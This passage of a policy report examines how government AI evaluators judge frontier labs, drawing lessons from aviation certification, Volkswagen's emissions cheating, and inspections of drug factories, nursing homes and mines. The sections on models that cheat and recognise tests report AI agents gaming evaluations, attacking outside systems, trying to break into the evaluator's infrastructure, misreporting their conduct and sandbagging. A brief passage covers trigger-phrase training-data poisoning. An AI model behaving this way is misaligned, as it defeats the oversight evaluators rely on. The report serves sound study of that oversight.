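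Anthropic's delay of November 2026 is stronger evidence, because no accident prompted it. The company postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted a higher standard of alignment and better protection against theft of the weights, according to the statement quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and had limited its staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring.

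Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continued. Lifland thought that figure was slightly too low. The estimate covers only the effect on the pace of AI progress, and a short delay could still leave the next model better protected.

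The delay came nine months after Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, so the company acted more cautiously than its written policy required. This counts against the idea that safety limits simply loosen over time. But it also leaves the public relying on Anthropic's judgement, because the company set the higher standard itself and will decide when it has met it.

### Telling drift from learning

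A lab should be able to relax a safety rule when it learns that the danger is smaller than it feared, so the reason it gives helps show whether the change is justified. Anthropic excluded insiders from its 2025 security standard because it thought the most likely route to a biological attack was many people getting round a model's safeguards, and few employees could steal the model. Evidence could refute that claim about the danger. The main reason for dropping the promise to pause, however, was competition. A rival's behaviour may change what it is sensible for a lab to do, but it does not make the lab's own model less dangerous. Anthropic partly recognises this by promising in its policy to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models pose the same risk.

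Relaxing a limit just before a model would break it deserves more suspicion than relaxing it years ahead. Anthropic says it rewrote its policy before reaching the levels at which the old promises would have been hardest to keep. The timing of the insider exclusion looks more awkward, because it took effect in the same month that the company first had to apply the standard.

The best evidence would come from predictions that a lab writes down in advance. NASA had predicted that an O-ring would lose at most 0.090 inch. When one lost 0.171 inch, its analysis was wrong or incomplete, and an organisation that was learning would have stopped flying until it knew why. A lab could state before training how often it expects a model to evade monitoring or attack a forbidden target, and what it will do if the rate is higher. An outside body would need to see the prediction before the result.

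Evaluators could also judge each new model by old rules. The published versions of Anthropic's safety policy make this partly possible, but the 2023 version left the protections for its higher levels largely undefined, so nobody can be sure whether today's models would satisfy it. AISI could instead keep a fixed set of safeguard tests and run them with the same effort on every model it receives. If newer models did worse and labs released them anyway, that would be good evidence of drift. Outsiders would see this evidence only if AISI published the results.

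## How do evaluators judge a system that the lab understands better?

Evaluators run their own tests, but they rely on the lab's staff and records for much of what they need to know. Aircraft regulators have relied on manufacturers in a similar way for decades. The arrangement failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX because people who knew of a danger did not pass it on. AI evaluators can learn more with deeper access, larger computing budgets and fuller disclosure by labs. Some AI models also cheat on tests or recognise that they are being tested, a problem that aircraft regulators do not have.

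### How aircraft regulators came to judge people

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve each new airliner design. In *Watching the Watchmaker* (2009), the sociologist John Downer argued that the agency cannot fully check an aircraft itself, so it judges the engineers who can. The study was published in a journal in 2010 as *Trust and technology*.

One of Downer's examples is a test in which engineers fire birds from a cannon into a running jet engine. The birds have to hit the engine where it is most vulnerable, but that point depends on the shape of the blades and on the birds' weight and speed. The FAA set the speed at 200 knots and argued that a faster bird would put less stress on the blade, which a pilots' association doubted. An airliner has to pass many tests, and most of them rest on judgements like these.

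Downer argues that more staff would not solve the problem, because much of an engineer's knowledge comes from working on the system. The FAA therefore appoints some of the manufacturer's own engineers, called designees, to check designs and oversee tests on its behalf. The manufacturer pays them, and they usually have 15 to 20 years' experience. The FAA's two main branches had about three designees per certification employee in 1980 and eleven by 1992. Government auditors concluded in 1993 that designees did 90% to 95% of the regulatory work. The FAA delegated most in areas such as advanced computer systems, where its own staff understood least.

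Downer calls this "second-order" regulation. FAA officials know enough to follow the specialists' conversations, but not enough to design an aircraft. They learn which engineers are competent and honest, partly through gossip. Downer thought the officials would probably notice if important people had serious doubts about a design.

Defenders of the system add that manufacturers have their own reasons to build safe aircraft. After a series of accidents in the 1970s and 1980s, airlines cancelled options to buy the DC-10, and its maker eventually had to merge with Boeing. But Downer also pointed out that a manufacturer may stake the whole company on a new design, and that an engineer is unlikely to be the most impartial judge of a system they helped build.

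### What the regulator did not know about the 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Fortune (2020) reported that in both crashes a flight-control system called MCAS kept pushing the nose down because a single sensor had failed.

The FAA at first reserved the right to review MCAS itself, but late in the process it handed final approval back to Boeing, according to Insurance Journal's (2020) summary of an investigation by the Transportation Department's inspector general. Boeing had also changed MCAS so that it could push the plane's nose down much further. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports the inspector general's finding that the company did not submit certification documents on the change. Some FAA engineers did not fully understand how MCAS worked until after the first crash.

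In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and concluded that such a delay could be "catastrophic". Boeing assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. It did not tell the FAA or its customers about the slower response, because the FAA did not require it to, according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*.

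This is a serious problem for second-order regulation. Downer expected engineers' doubts to reach the regulator through everyday contact, but at Boeing an important doubt stayed inside the company. Information also failed to spread within the FAA. Courthouse News reported that the agency's flight-test staff had heard about the change to MCAS, while the engineers certifying the aircraft and the officials approving pilot training told the inspector general that they had not. AISI could have the same problem, since in 2024 it gave each group of its testers only the information that group needed. That protects a lab's secrets but makes it less likely that someone will connect two facts that look harmless separately.

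Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the 737 MAX's certification had followed the rules. The House Transportation Committee Democratic staff's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) replied that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the rules were flawed. According to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021), the inspector general later found that the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA were still not independent enough.

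The FAA could not fully rely even on tests it took part in. While it was deciding whether the MAX could fly again, Boeing improperly influenced simulator tests of how fast pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, according to an investigation by Senate Commerce Committee staff.

### Volkswagen's two sets of results

Unlike Boeing, which left out information, Volkswagen built a product that gave false results. From 2008 it sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the official emissions test from cues such as steering wheel position, speed and engine running time. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and turned them down on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

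Regulators could have repeated the official test for years without noticing the difference. Researchers at West Virginia University found it by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads, which the software did not recognise as a test. They reported it in 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year. It admitted the deception in September 2015, only after regulators with the power to block sales made clear that they would not approve its next diesel models without a proper explanation.

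### Whether expertise changes what inspectors find

An agency can also reduce its dependence on firms by training its own staff. In *Regulator Heterogeneity and Endogenous Efforts to Close the Information Asymmetry Gap*, Macher, Mayo and Nickerson (2011) found that the results of US Food and Drug Administration inspections of drug factories depended partly on each inspector's training and experience.

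*Exploring the Information Asymmetry Gap*, a 2007 draft, covers 14,162 inspections by 783 inspectors between 1990 and 2003. It estimates how likely each inspector was to find a breach serious enough for official action, after allowing for differences in products, factories and past results. Inspectors who had taken a course on sterilisation were about 26 percentage points more likely to find one. A course on active ingredients lowered the probability by about 33 points. The second course may have taught inspectors which irregularities did not matter, though the data cannot confirm this.

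Recent practice also mattered. Inspectors who had done ten inspections in the previous year were about 20 percentage points more likely to find a serious breach than those who had done five. Experience from the year before that generally made no significant difference, and Macher and colleagues suggested that this is because inspectors forget what they learned.

The study suggests that an agency gets worse at finding problems when experienced inspectors leave or stop inspecting, though it measures only what inspectors decided, not whether they were right. More recently, the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that departures had left the same agency with many relatively inexperienced drug inspectors. AI evaluators probably need regular practice even more than drug inspectors do, because models change much faster than factories.

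### Access and time

Outside evaluators differ in how much access they have to a frontier model, and Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels. At the lowest, evaluators can only send the model requests and read its answers, and they get little other information. At the middle level, they can see or change some of its internals. At the highest, they have full access to its internals and comprehensive information about the model.

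An evaluator with the lowest level of access can see that a model failed a task but may not be able to tell why. The model may lack the ability, a filter may have stopped it, or the model may have held back. AISI can rule out the filter because developers let it switch off their cyber filters as a trusted testing partner. But it does not always see a model's full reasoning, and it had to leave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of part of a 2026 study for that reason. Permission to fine-tune a model would help evaluators find out whether it was hiding an ability. To prevent leaks, a lab may insist that evaluators work on its own secure systems.

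Evaluators with little time can miss faults in their own tests. An automated test produces a transcript, a full record of what the model wrote and did, which can run to dozens of pages. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a systematic review of 6,390 transcripts, more than anyone could read closely in a few days. The review found refusals and faulty tools, either of which can make a model look less capable than it is.

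Long tasks make the shortage of time worse. GPT-6 Astra typically needed almost two days to break into AISI's hardest test network. An evaluator with three days, as Apollo Research had, could run several attempts at once but would not have time to find and fix a fault in the setup and then run them all again. Earlier access is the obvious remedy. Software can also save some time. AISI has released one tool that helps evaluators follow what an agent did and another that stops a test once the result is precise enough, according to its list of publications.

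### The computing budget

Evaluators also have to end a test at some point, usually by limiting the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. If the model reaches the limit, the evaluator records a failure, even though the model might have succeeded with more tokens.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in summer 2026, shows how much the token limit matters. AISI gave models hacking tasks with up to 50 million tokens per attempt and recorded how many tokens each success took. It could then work out what the results would have been with lower limits and estimate each model's time horizon, which here means the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes 80% of the time.

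| | Limit of 2.5 million tokens | Limit of 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The most capable models | About 2 hours | About 14 hours |
| One recent model | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours |

With 20 times as many tokens, the estimate for the most capable models became seven times as long. If a lab had promised stronger protections for any model that could reliably do a skilled hacker's full day of work, an evaluator using the lower token limit would report that the model was far below that threshold, while one using the higher limit would find the same model well above it.

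The extra computing does not have to be expensive. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* put the average cost of an attempt with the higher limit at about $10, and the highest at under $60. AISI gives each model five attempts at each of its 71 shorter hacking tasks, which would cost about $3,550 per model at $10 an attempt. This is a rough figure because prices vary between models, but it is small relative to AISI's budget.

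The number of tokens needed rises faster for the hardest tasks. Each doubling of the token limit raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so each further gain of that size took twice as many additional tokens as the one before. About 8% of the tasks in the March study took between 10 million and 50 million tokens to solve. No model completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, with fewer than 30 million.

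Testing with a low token limit also understates progress, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. Among models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizon was about 60% steeper when AISI used the higher limit. A government that relied on tests with the lower limit would think it had more time to prepare than it did.

These findings are strongest for hacking, where a model can see whether its attack has worked. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested models in several fields and found that extra tokens helped much less with medical questions. In some tests, they also told models whether each answer was right and let them try again. An attacker who breaks into a computer gets that kind of feedback, but someone following a model's advice on biology may not find out for weeks that it was wrong.

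Evaluators can close most of this gap themselves. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a model's score at a range of limits rather than at just one. If the score is still rising at the highest limit, readers can tell that the evaluator has not found the most the model can do. AISI now tests models at several limits and is trying to predict the results of expensive tests from cheaper ones.

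### Training, internal results and changes after release

Evaluators who know little about how a lab trained a model can misread a good score, because they cannot tell whether the training included similar questions. Keeping test questions private reduces this risk.

Hidden behaviour is harder to rule out. In October 2025 AISI reported work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggesting that attackers could tamper with a model's training data more easily than researchers had thought. An attacker could train the model to misbehave only when a prompt contained a particular phrase, and an evaluator who never used the phrase would see nothing wrong. To look for this kind of tampering, evaluators would need to know where the training data came from and how the lab had checked it.

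The lab's internal results are probably the easiest information to share, and the 737 MAX shows what can happen when a company withholds such results. A lab may have seen a model evade monitoring once during training, or found that an early version did better on a dangerous task than the one it gave to evaluators. AISI asked labs for their own test results in 2024, but such requests are not enough if evaluators do not know which results exist. It would be better to require labs to report any result an evaluator would reasonably want to know, and to disclose any changes made to the model or its safeguards since the test. AISI cannot impose this requirement itself.

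After release, users connect the model to new tools and find better ways to prompt it. Computing also gets cheaper, so many more people may be able to afford an attack that only a wealthy group could pay for at launch. A test before release cannot measure these changes. Evaluators can retest the model from time to time, but they also need reports of misuse and accidents. The lab sees most of these first because it runs the service. But if it has published the model's weights, nobody can fully see how people use it.

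### Models that cheat

Some models break a test's rules to try to pass it. In AISI's hacking tests, a model must find a hidden string of characters by attacking a simulated system. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines "cheating" as using a shortcut that the rules forbid or that falls outside the task. Without being told to cheat, models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that were not the target, and probed the testing software to see whether it would reveal the answer.

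AISI used another AI model to search its test records for cheating. The search covered 475 attempts by each of five models, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). All five sometimes cheated. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of its attempts, The Decoder reported in *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The true rates could be higher, because the monitoring model may have missed some cases.

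In one test, AISI had made a mistake that left the task impossible to solve. The model kept trying workarounds, and eventually wrote and ran a program on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI said it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

Asking the models about their behaviour did not help much. They did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. Reading their reasoning was not enough either, because models often cheated without mentioning it. In other cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

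A model that cheats successfully on a test looks more capable than it is. AISI's staff read the test records by hand before publishing results, and they believe undetected cheating has not raised their published scores. They cannot be certain, since their count would not include any cheating they missed. CAISI, the American centre, says it has found the same problem and built a tool to search its old test records for cheating.

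More capable models did not cheat more often. AISI concluded that how a lab trains a model strongly affects how much the model cheats. This is another reason for evaluators to ask about training, because a lab that knows which rewards encouraged cheating may be able to change them. Until labs can prevent cheating, evaluators will have to spend part of a short testing period checking whether a model's successes were real.

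### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or deliberately underperform on tests of its abilities. Either would make it look less dangerous than it is. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them, but a model could produce similarly misleading results without anyone at the lab intending it. Models learn from huge amounts of text, including descriptions of AI tests, and many tests contain obvious clues, such as a company with no history or an implausibly convenient chance to misbehave.

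Labs have reported signs in their system cards that models can tell when they are being tested. In September 2025 Anthropic wrote in its card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model recognised many of the company's alignment tests as tests, and generally behaved unusually well when it did. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed some of the internal activity associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved more in some cases. This experiment is better evidence than a model's remarks about being tested, because it suggests that the recognition affected the model's behaviour, but running it required access to the model's internals.

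OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra does not settle how such recognition affects behavior. In AISI's tests, the model often suspected that it was in a simulation but still attacked outside targets in some runs. If it behaved better when it suspected a test, the real rate of attacks could be higher than AISI measured. Or Astra may have attacked more freely because it thought no real system was at risk, in which case the test would overstate the danger.

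Evaluators can make their tests more realistic, for example by basing them on records of real use, though a lab may be reluctant to share those records for privacy reasons. They can also compare how a model behaves in tests with how it behaves after release. AISI has studied ways to catch "sandbagging", or deliberately performing below one's ability, and in December 2025 it reported an exercise comparing ten of them. The West Virginia researchers had a measurement taken in ordinary use that the product had no means of recognising. None of these methods gives evaluators an equivalent, because a model can read everything they put in front of it.

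### What governments know that labs do not

Governments have some information that labs lack. Their intelligence and security agencies know which groups are trying to build weapons or break into important networks, what those groups can already do and where they get stuck. A lab's tests may show that a model can explain a difficult step in making a weapon, but the lab may not know whether attackers have already solved that step or have been stuck on it for years. The model is much more dangerous if they are still stuck.

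The evaluators can use this knowledge without revealing all of it. Security agencies have helped AISI and CAISI with their hacking tests, and CAISI can run some of its tests in classified facilities. A lab has a good reason to cooperate with such tests even when no law requires it, because it cannot get the same information from a private evaluator.

Secrecy limits how much the lab can learn from officials. If they say that a model's answer is dangerous but cannot explain why, the lab has to trust them, much as the FAA had to trust Boeing's engineers. The lab may add protections in the wrong place, or suspect that the officials are exaggerating. Some governments could give a fuller explanation to lab employees with security clearances, but those employees could not share it with most of the colleagues who had to add the protections.

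## When does trust between inspector and firm make people safer?

Trust between an inspector and a firm makes people safer when it brings out information the inspector can use and the firm would lose something by abusing that trust. Studies of nursing homes and mines support this fairly well. In Australian mines, inspectors who almost never punished anyone failed to protect workers, but managers stopped talking openly once prosecution became common. AISI and CAISI cannot punish a lab themselves, so they depend on labs benefiting from candor and on milder threats, such as publishing a bad result.

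In *Regulation and the Role of Trust*, Gunningham and Sinclair (2009) define trust partly as a willingness to be vulnerable. A mine that reports a near miss gives the inspectorate evidence that could help convict it, so it will report only if it expects fair treatment. Inspectors are vulnerable too, because they accept some of what a firm tells them without checking.

Inspectors have good reason to trust a firm's account if the firm has disclosed problems before and later checks have confirmed what it said. Knowing the manager for years and getting on well is a much weaker reason. Frequent contact produces both kinds of trust, so an inspector can easily mistake familiarity for a record of honesty. Aviation officials knew Boeing's engineers well, for instance, but did not learn that a test pilot had reacted slowly to MCAS.

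### The enforcement game

In *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, Scholz (1984) used game theory to work out when a selfish firm would cooperate with an inspector. The firm can comply or evade. The agency can be flexible, accepting any method that achieves the purpose of a rule, or strict, insisting on the letter of it. Each chooses without knowing what the other will do. Scholz illustrated the game with a firm that pollutes the air:

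| | Agency is flexible | Agency is strict |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm complies** | Firm pays $2 million (R); pollution falls by 100 tons | Firm pays $4 million (S); pollution falls by 125 tons |
| **Firm evades** | Firm pays $1 million (T); pollution falls by 50 tons | Firm pays $3 million (P); pollution falls by 75 tons |

The letters stand for the firm's payoffs. T is the temptation to cheat a flexible agency, R the reward when both cooperate, P the punishment when neither does, and S the "sucker" payoff of a firm that complies and gets strict treatment anyway. The values are negative because they are costs, with T = −1, R = −2, P = −3 and S = −4.

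If the two sides meet only once, the firm saves $1 million by evading and the agency cuts pollution by another 25 tons by being strict, whatever the other does. They therefore end up cutting 75 tons at a cost of $3 million, although both would prefer to cut 100 tons at a cost of $2 million.

The figures are only illustrative, but Scholz had studied a real Californian firm that faced this problem. The firm cut emissions by changing its production process, which cost less than the equipment the law required. During the change, neither the firm nor the agency could be sure of the other. The firm reported its progress in formal letters, which the agency would discuss only unofficially, by phone.

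Cooperation becomes possible when the two sides expect to keep meeting. Suppose the agency follows a strategy called tit for tat: it starts out flexible, and in each later round it is strict if the firm evaded in the round before and flexible if the firm complied. Let w be the weight that the firm puts on the next round compared with this one. It is a number between 0 and 1, and it combines the lower value of later money with the chance that there will be another round at all. The firm's total payoffs are then:

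- Always comply: R + wR + w²R + … = R/(1 − w)
- Always evade: T + wP + w²P + … = T + wP/(1 − w)

Compliance is better when R/(1 − w) is greater than T + wP/(1 − w). Multiplying both sides by (1 − w) gives R > T − wT + wP, which rearranges to:

**w > (T − R)/(T − P)**

The top of the fraction is what the firm gains by cheating once, and the bottom is the difference between its payoffs when it gets away with cheating and when it is punished. With Scholz's numbers the fraction is 1/2, so the firm should comply if w is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5 it does equally well either way.

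Scholz estimated that a typical company at the time had a w of about 0.8. Such a firm would lose the equivalent of $10 million by always complying and $13 million by always evading. A firm close to bankruptcy might have a w of only 0.4, because it cares little about later years. It would lose about $3.3 million by complying and $3 million by evading, so it would cheat.

A firm could also evade in every other round. To rule that out, w must be greater than (T − R)/(R − S), which is again 0.5 here. When the two fractions differ, w must be greater than the larger one.

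The model assumes that by the end of each round the agency knows what the firm did. Scholz treated slow detection as a longer round, which makes punishment more distant and lowers w. If discovery took two years instead of one, a w of 0.8 would fall to 0.64. If it took four years, w would be about 0.41, and the same firm would do better by evading. If the agency never found out, the firm would have no reason to comply.

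The agency's incentives can also undermine cooperation. If flexibility wins the agency political support that it values as much as preventing 26 tons of pollution, it will be flexible whatever the firm does, and the firm will evade every time. Scholz called this the equivalent of capture.

### The enforcement pyramid

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite gave regulators a practical version of this strategy in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They pictured an agency's responses as a pyramid, with most cases staying at the wide base, where inspectors persuade and advise. The higher levels are warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, and finally the suspension or loss of the firm's licence. The inspector starts at the bottom, moves up if the firm does not cooperate, and comes back down when it does. Ayres and Braithwaite also wanted public interest groups to take part, an arrangement they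 called tripartism.

Persuasion works in this scheme because the firm can see what will follow if it refuses. The steps between persuasion and the most drastic penalty matter too, because firms know that an agency will rarely use that penalty.

The agency does not have to punish often. Scholz cites Chester Bowles, who worked on American price controls during the Second World War. Bowles thought that about 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would always break it, and the other 75% would probably obey, but only if the threat to punish the 5% was convincing. Gunningham and Sinclair argue that a few well-chosen prosecutions a year can be enough, because firms respond to what they believe will happen.

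A study of safety inspections in California gives good evidence that inspections backed by penalties work. Inspectors usually go where they expect trouble, which makes it hard to tell what their visits achieve. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, avoided this problem by comparing 409 workplaces that the regulator had picked at random with 409 similar workplaces that had been eligible but not chosen. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no effect on jobs, wages or sales.

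Each visit combined advice, a search for hazards and the possibility of a fine, so the study cannot separate the effect of the penalties from that of the advice or the search. It also did not measure trust. It does show that an inspector can make a workplace safer even without a particular reason for choosing it.

### Nursing homes that felt trusted

Braithwaite and Toni Makkai collected some of the best numerical evidence on trust. In 1987 the Australian government began taking over the inspection of nursing homes from the states and introduced 31 standards for matters such as health care, privacy and safety. According to *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1996), a team of at least two people, including a nurse, spent an average of six and a half hours in each home and rated it on each standard. The inspectors then discussed the ratings with the staff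 and agreed on a plan to fix any problems.

The researchers studied 410 homes and interviewed the directors of nursing. For 341 of the homes, they also had results from a second inspection, mostly 18 to 20 months later. The ratings were unusually consistent. When independent inspectors rated the same 50 homes, the reliability of their scores was between 0.93 and 0.96, where 1 is perfect.

*Trust and Compliance* (Braithwaite, 1994) reported that compliance improved more in nursing homes whose managers felt that inspectors had trusted them. A good starting record does not explain this by itself, because the study looked at improvement. But the inspectors were warier of homes that seemed likely to get worse, so some of the link may reflect their good judgement of which homes would improve.

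The 1996 paper tested several aspects of fairness, including consistency and impartiality, but only managers' sense that they had some control over the process predicted improvement. *Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards* (1994), from the same project, found that compliance fell after visits by teams that stigmatised homes for their failures. Homes did best with teams that disapproved of the breach but treated the staff with respect, and homes with tolerant teams came in between. Respectful disapproval worked only where the team and the home had an existing link, which is some evidence that a continuing relationship helps when an inspector has bad news.

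Penalties seemed to matter less than the pyramid would suggest. Braithwaite and Makkai's *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* found some evidence that nursing home managers complied more when they expected inspectors to detect breaches. The expected likelihood and severity of punishment made no difference. However, every home in the study could lose its government funding or its licence. The results therefore show that trust helped in a system with penalties, but not how it would work without them.

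Inspectors may also not use the penalties they have. *Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007) describes a visit to an American nursing home where a patient had died after nurses failed to attempt resuscitation. The inspectors thought the home should probably close, but they responded weakly because a lawyer for another home had recently given them a gruelling time and they did not want to go through that again.

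### Mines before and after a disaster

In the 1980s and early 1990s, before going to the other extreme, mine inspectors in New South Wales relied almost entirely on giving advice. At the Baryulgil asbestos mine, where many workers later died of asbestos-related disease, inspectors routinely warned managers before a visit, giving them time to clean up and hide the worst breaches. In the seven years before 1996, 33 people died in the state's coal mines and the inspectorate did not prosecute anyone. Inspectors and managers had close, friendly relations, but their trust rested on familiarity.

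In November 1996 four miners at the Gretley colliery broke through into old, flooded workings and drowned. Under pressure from the public and the main mining union, the government set up an investigations unit staffed largely by former police officers. Between 1999 and August 2008 the unit and the inspectorate brought 33 successful prosecutions, some against individual managers.

Gunningham and Sinclair studied what happened next at 13 mines belonging to three companies. They did 151 interviews at the mines and also spoke to executives, inspectors and union officials. Managers said they now risked prosecution even when they had been conscientious. They became reluctant to report incidents and brought in lawyers at the start of an investigation. One inspector said managers refused to talk without a lawyer 10% to 20% of the time. A company complained that the lessons of a fatal accident took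 more than two years to reach other mines, because nobody involved would speak until the case was over.

Inspectors became guarded as well. Many stopped giving advice, in case a company used it as a defence in court. Companies also accused the department of breaking informal promises, such as one to approve a type of diesel equipment. Inspectors sometimes found basic breaches at mines that had just passed the company's own audit.

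The interviews are convincing evidence that information stopped flowing, because managers and inspectors both said so and had little reason to agree. They are much weaker evidence that miners became less safe, because Gunningham and Sinclair found no reliable statistics on this and the managers had an interest in blaming prosecutions.

A minority of inspectors kept the trust of the mines they visited. They gave advice first, told managers in advance when they were considering citing a serious breach, and took formal action if managers would not cooperate. One described himself as "80 per cent advisor and 20 per cent policeman". Inspectors who specialised in engineering also held regular meetings with mine engineers, and nearly every mine sent someone. Nobody took minutes, and people could raise problems without fear of prosecution.

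Gunningham and Sinclair concluded that inspectors should reserve prosecution for people who were clearly at fault, and should consider it even when a dangerous practice had not yet hurt anyone. This policy would punish the behaviour that causes accidents while leaving honest managers free to report accidents. It would also need political support. They cite Christine Parker's "compliance trap", in which a regulator that makes tough demands without such support provokes the industry into lobbying to weaken the regulator's powers.

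### Relational regulation in laboratories

Outside inspectors see a workplace only occasionally. Ruthanne Huising and Susan Silbey spent six years observing people who worked on safety inside a university as it created a system for managing laboratory hazards. In *Constructing Consequences for Noncompliance*, Huising and Silbey (2013) explain that laboratories are hard to supervise because professors have high status, outsiders struggle to understand the work, and university policy is only loosely connected to what people do at the bench. Frontier labs share at least the first two of these features.

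*Governing the gap* (Huising and Silbey, 2011) starts from the fact that no set of rules can anticipate everything that happens in practice. Some front-line managers coped by keeping work acceptably close to the rules, an approach the paper calls relational regulation. These managers talked openly about the gap between rule and practice, looked for the causes of a problem even outside their own job, pieced together different people's accounts, and then worked out a practical solution that those people could accept.

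Huising and Silbey argue that compliance came more from understanding how people depended on one another than from the formal system. A safety officer with this understanding would notice, for example, that a scientist's repeated breach began with a purchasing delay. The study shows how good relationships can solve problems that a checklist would miss, but it covers only one organisation and does not measure accidents.

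Good advice is also of little use if nobody checks whether people follow it. Safety staff at the University of California, Los Angeles, found members of a chemistry laboratory not wearing the required lab coats. They told the professor in charge but did not return to check for changes. Two months after that inspection, an accident in the laboratory killed an employee.

### What labs and evaluators gain from candour

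In AI testing, compliance means that a lab tells evaluators what it knows, including results it would rather keep quiet, and evasion means that it leaves something out. A flexible evaluator reports problems privately and gives the lab time to fix them, while a strict one publishes them or takes them to ministers.

Labs have little reason to hide some kinds of information. A lab that reveals a weak filter gets expert help fixing it before criminals find the flaw, as happened in the repeated rounds of testing and repair that OpenAI and Anthropic described in 2025. In the game's terms, the lab gains no more by hiding the flaw (T) than by cooperating (R), so it should be open even if the evaluator could never punish it.

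A lab could gain a great deal by staying silent about a result that might delay a release or lead to new regulation. We would therefore expect labs to be most candid about flaws they can fix quickly and least candid about evidence that a model is too dangerous to launch. The labs' accounts from 2025 fit this prediction but are weak evidence for it, because the labs chose the examples.

When a lab is candid with evaluators, they gain time and a better idea of where to look. In return, they have to tell the lab how their attacks worked and who else will see what it shares. AISI can offer a fairly stable relationship, but CAISI's leadership and reporting lines have been unsettled. A lab that gives CAISI an awkward result cannot be confident who will be using that result a year later. In Scholz's model, firms cooperate less when they expect conditions to change for the worse.

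### What an evaluator without penalties can threaten

AISI's most useful threat is to publish. A critical report can worry customers, investors and legislators, and AISI has shown it will publish unwelcome findings, as it did with GPT-6 Astra's attacks in simulations. The threat is less effective when the report describes dangerous capabilities, because a report that a model broke into a well-defended network also advertises how capable the model is. CAISI may be unable to make this threat if the reported order to stop publishing its evaluations still stands.

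Either body can also warn ministers or senior officials. British ministers have no power to stop a release, so a warning from AISI would matter mainly by making legislation more likely. CAISI's parent, the Commerce Department, has already forced two Anthropic models offline. This makes a warning from CAISI much more serious, but it may make labs more guarded, as prosecutions did with mine managers. CAISI lacks most of the middle of the pyramid, because it has few options between a private conversation and a shutdown.

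Withdrawing an endorsement is a weak threat, because neither body certifies models as safe. AISI could still refuse to let a lab quote its findings, or state publicly that it had too little time or access to reach a conclusion. Either step would embarrass a lab that had advertised its work with the government. AISI could also stop helping the lab, but it would then lose access to the lab's next model.

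### Whether these threats can sustain cooperation

The game suggests that they are often too weak for the information that matters most. Suppose a strict response leaves the firm in Scholz's example only slightly worse off than cooperation does, so that P is −2.2 instead of −3. The fraction (T − R)/(T − P) rises from 0.5 to about 0.83, and a firm with a w of 0.8 will now evade. If the strict response leaves the firm no worse off than cooperation, P equals R, the fraction is 1, and no firm will cooperate however much it cares about the future. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning applies to any evaluator whose strict response would do a lab little harm.

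A lab can also refuse to be tested, which a factory or a mine cannot do while it stays in business. If AISI became too strict, the lab could decline the next test, as Anthropic reportedly did with Mythos 5.1. A lab that withdraws gets bad publicity and loses expert help, so AISI can put pressure on it only until the pressure becomes worse for the lab than those losses.

Frequent releases give labs a reason to be honest with evaluators, because a lab that deceives an evaluator may soon have to work with it again. OpenAI released its two Astra models only about two months apart. But this discourages deception only if the evaluator finds out about it. If a lab keeps a test result to itself, the evaluator may never learn of it, and the lab would then face no consequences in the next round.

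An evaluator that cannot impose penalties would therefore probably do best to focus on detection. The nursing home managers responded more to the chance of detection than to the expected punishment, and AISI can improve detection without new legal powers. It could record what a lab disclosed before each test, then compare this with what its own testers found and what emerged after release. An omission would not always be dishonest, since the lab may not have known about the problem. But comparisons over several models would give AISI a better basis for deciding whether to trust the lab than how well their staff get on.

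## What happens when a lab withholds a model or a test goes wrong?

AISI has no legal way to obtain a model that a lab withholds. In September 2026, the White House asked two American labs to delay AISI's access to their models. Two months earlier, one of AISI's own tests had gone wrong when AI agents acted against real people on the live internet. No public evidence shows that the test led to the request. Cooperation continued after both events, and OpenAI gave AISI another unreleased model that November.

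### Early promises of access

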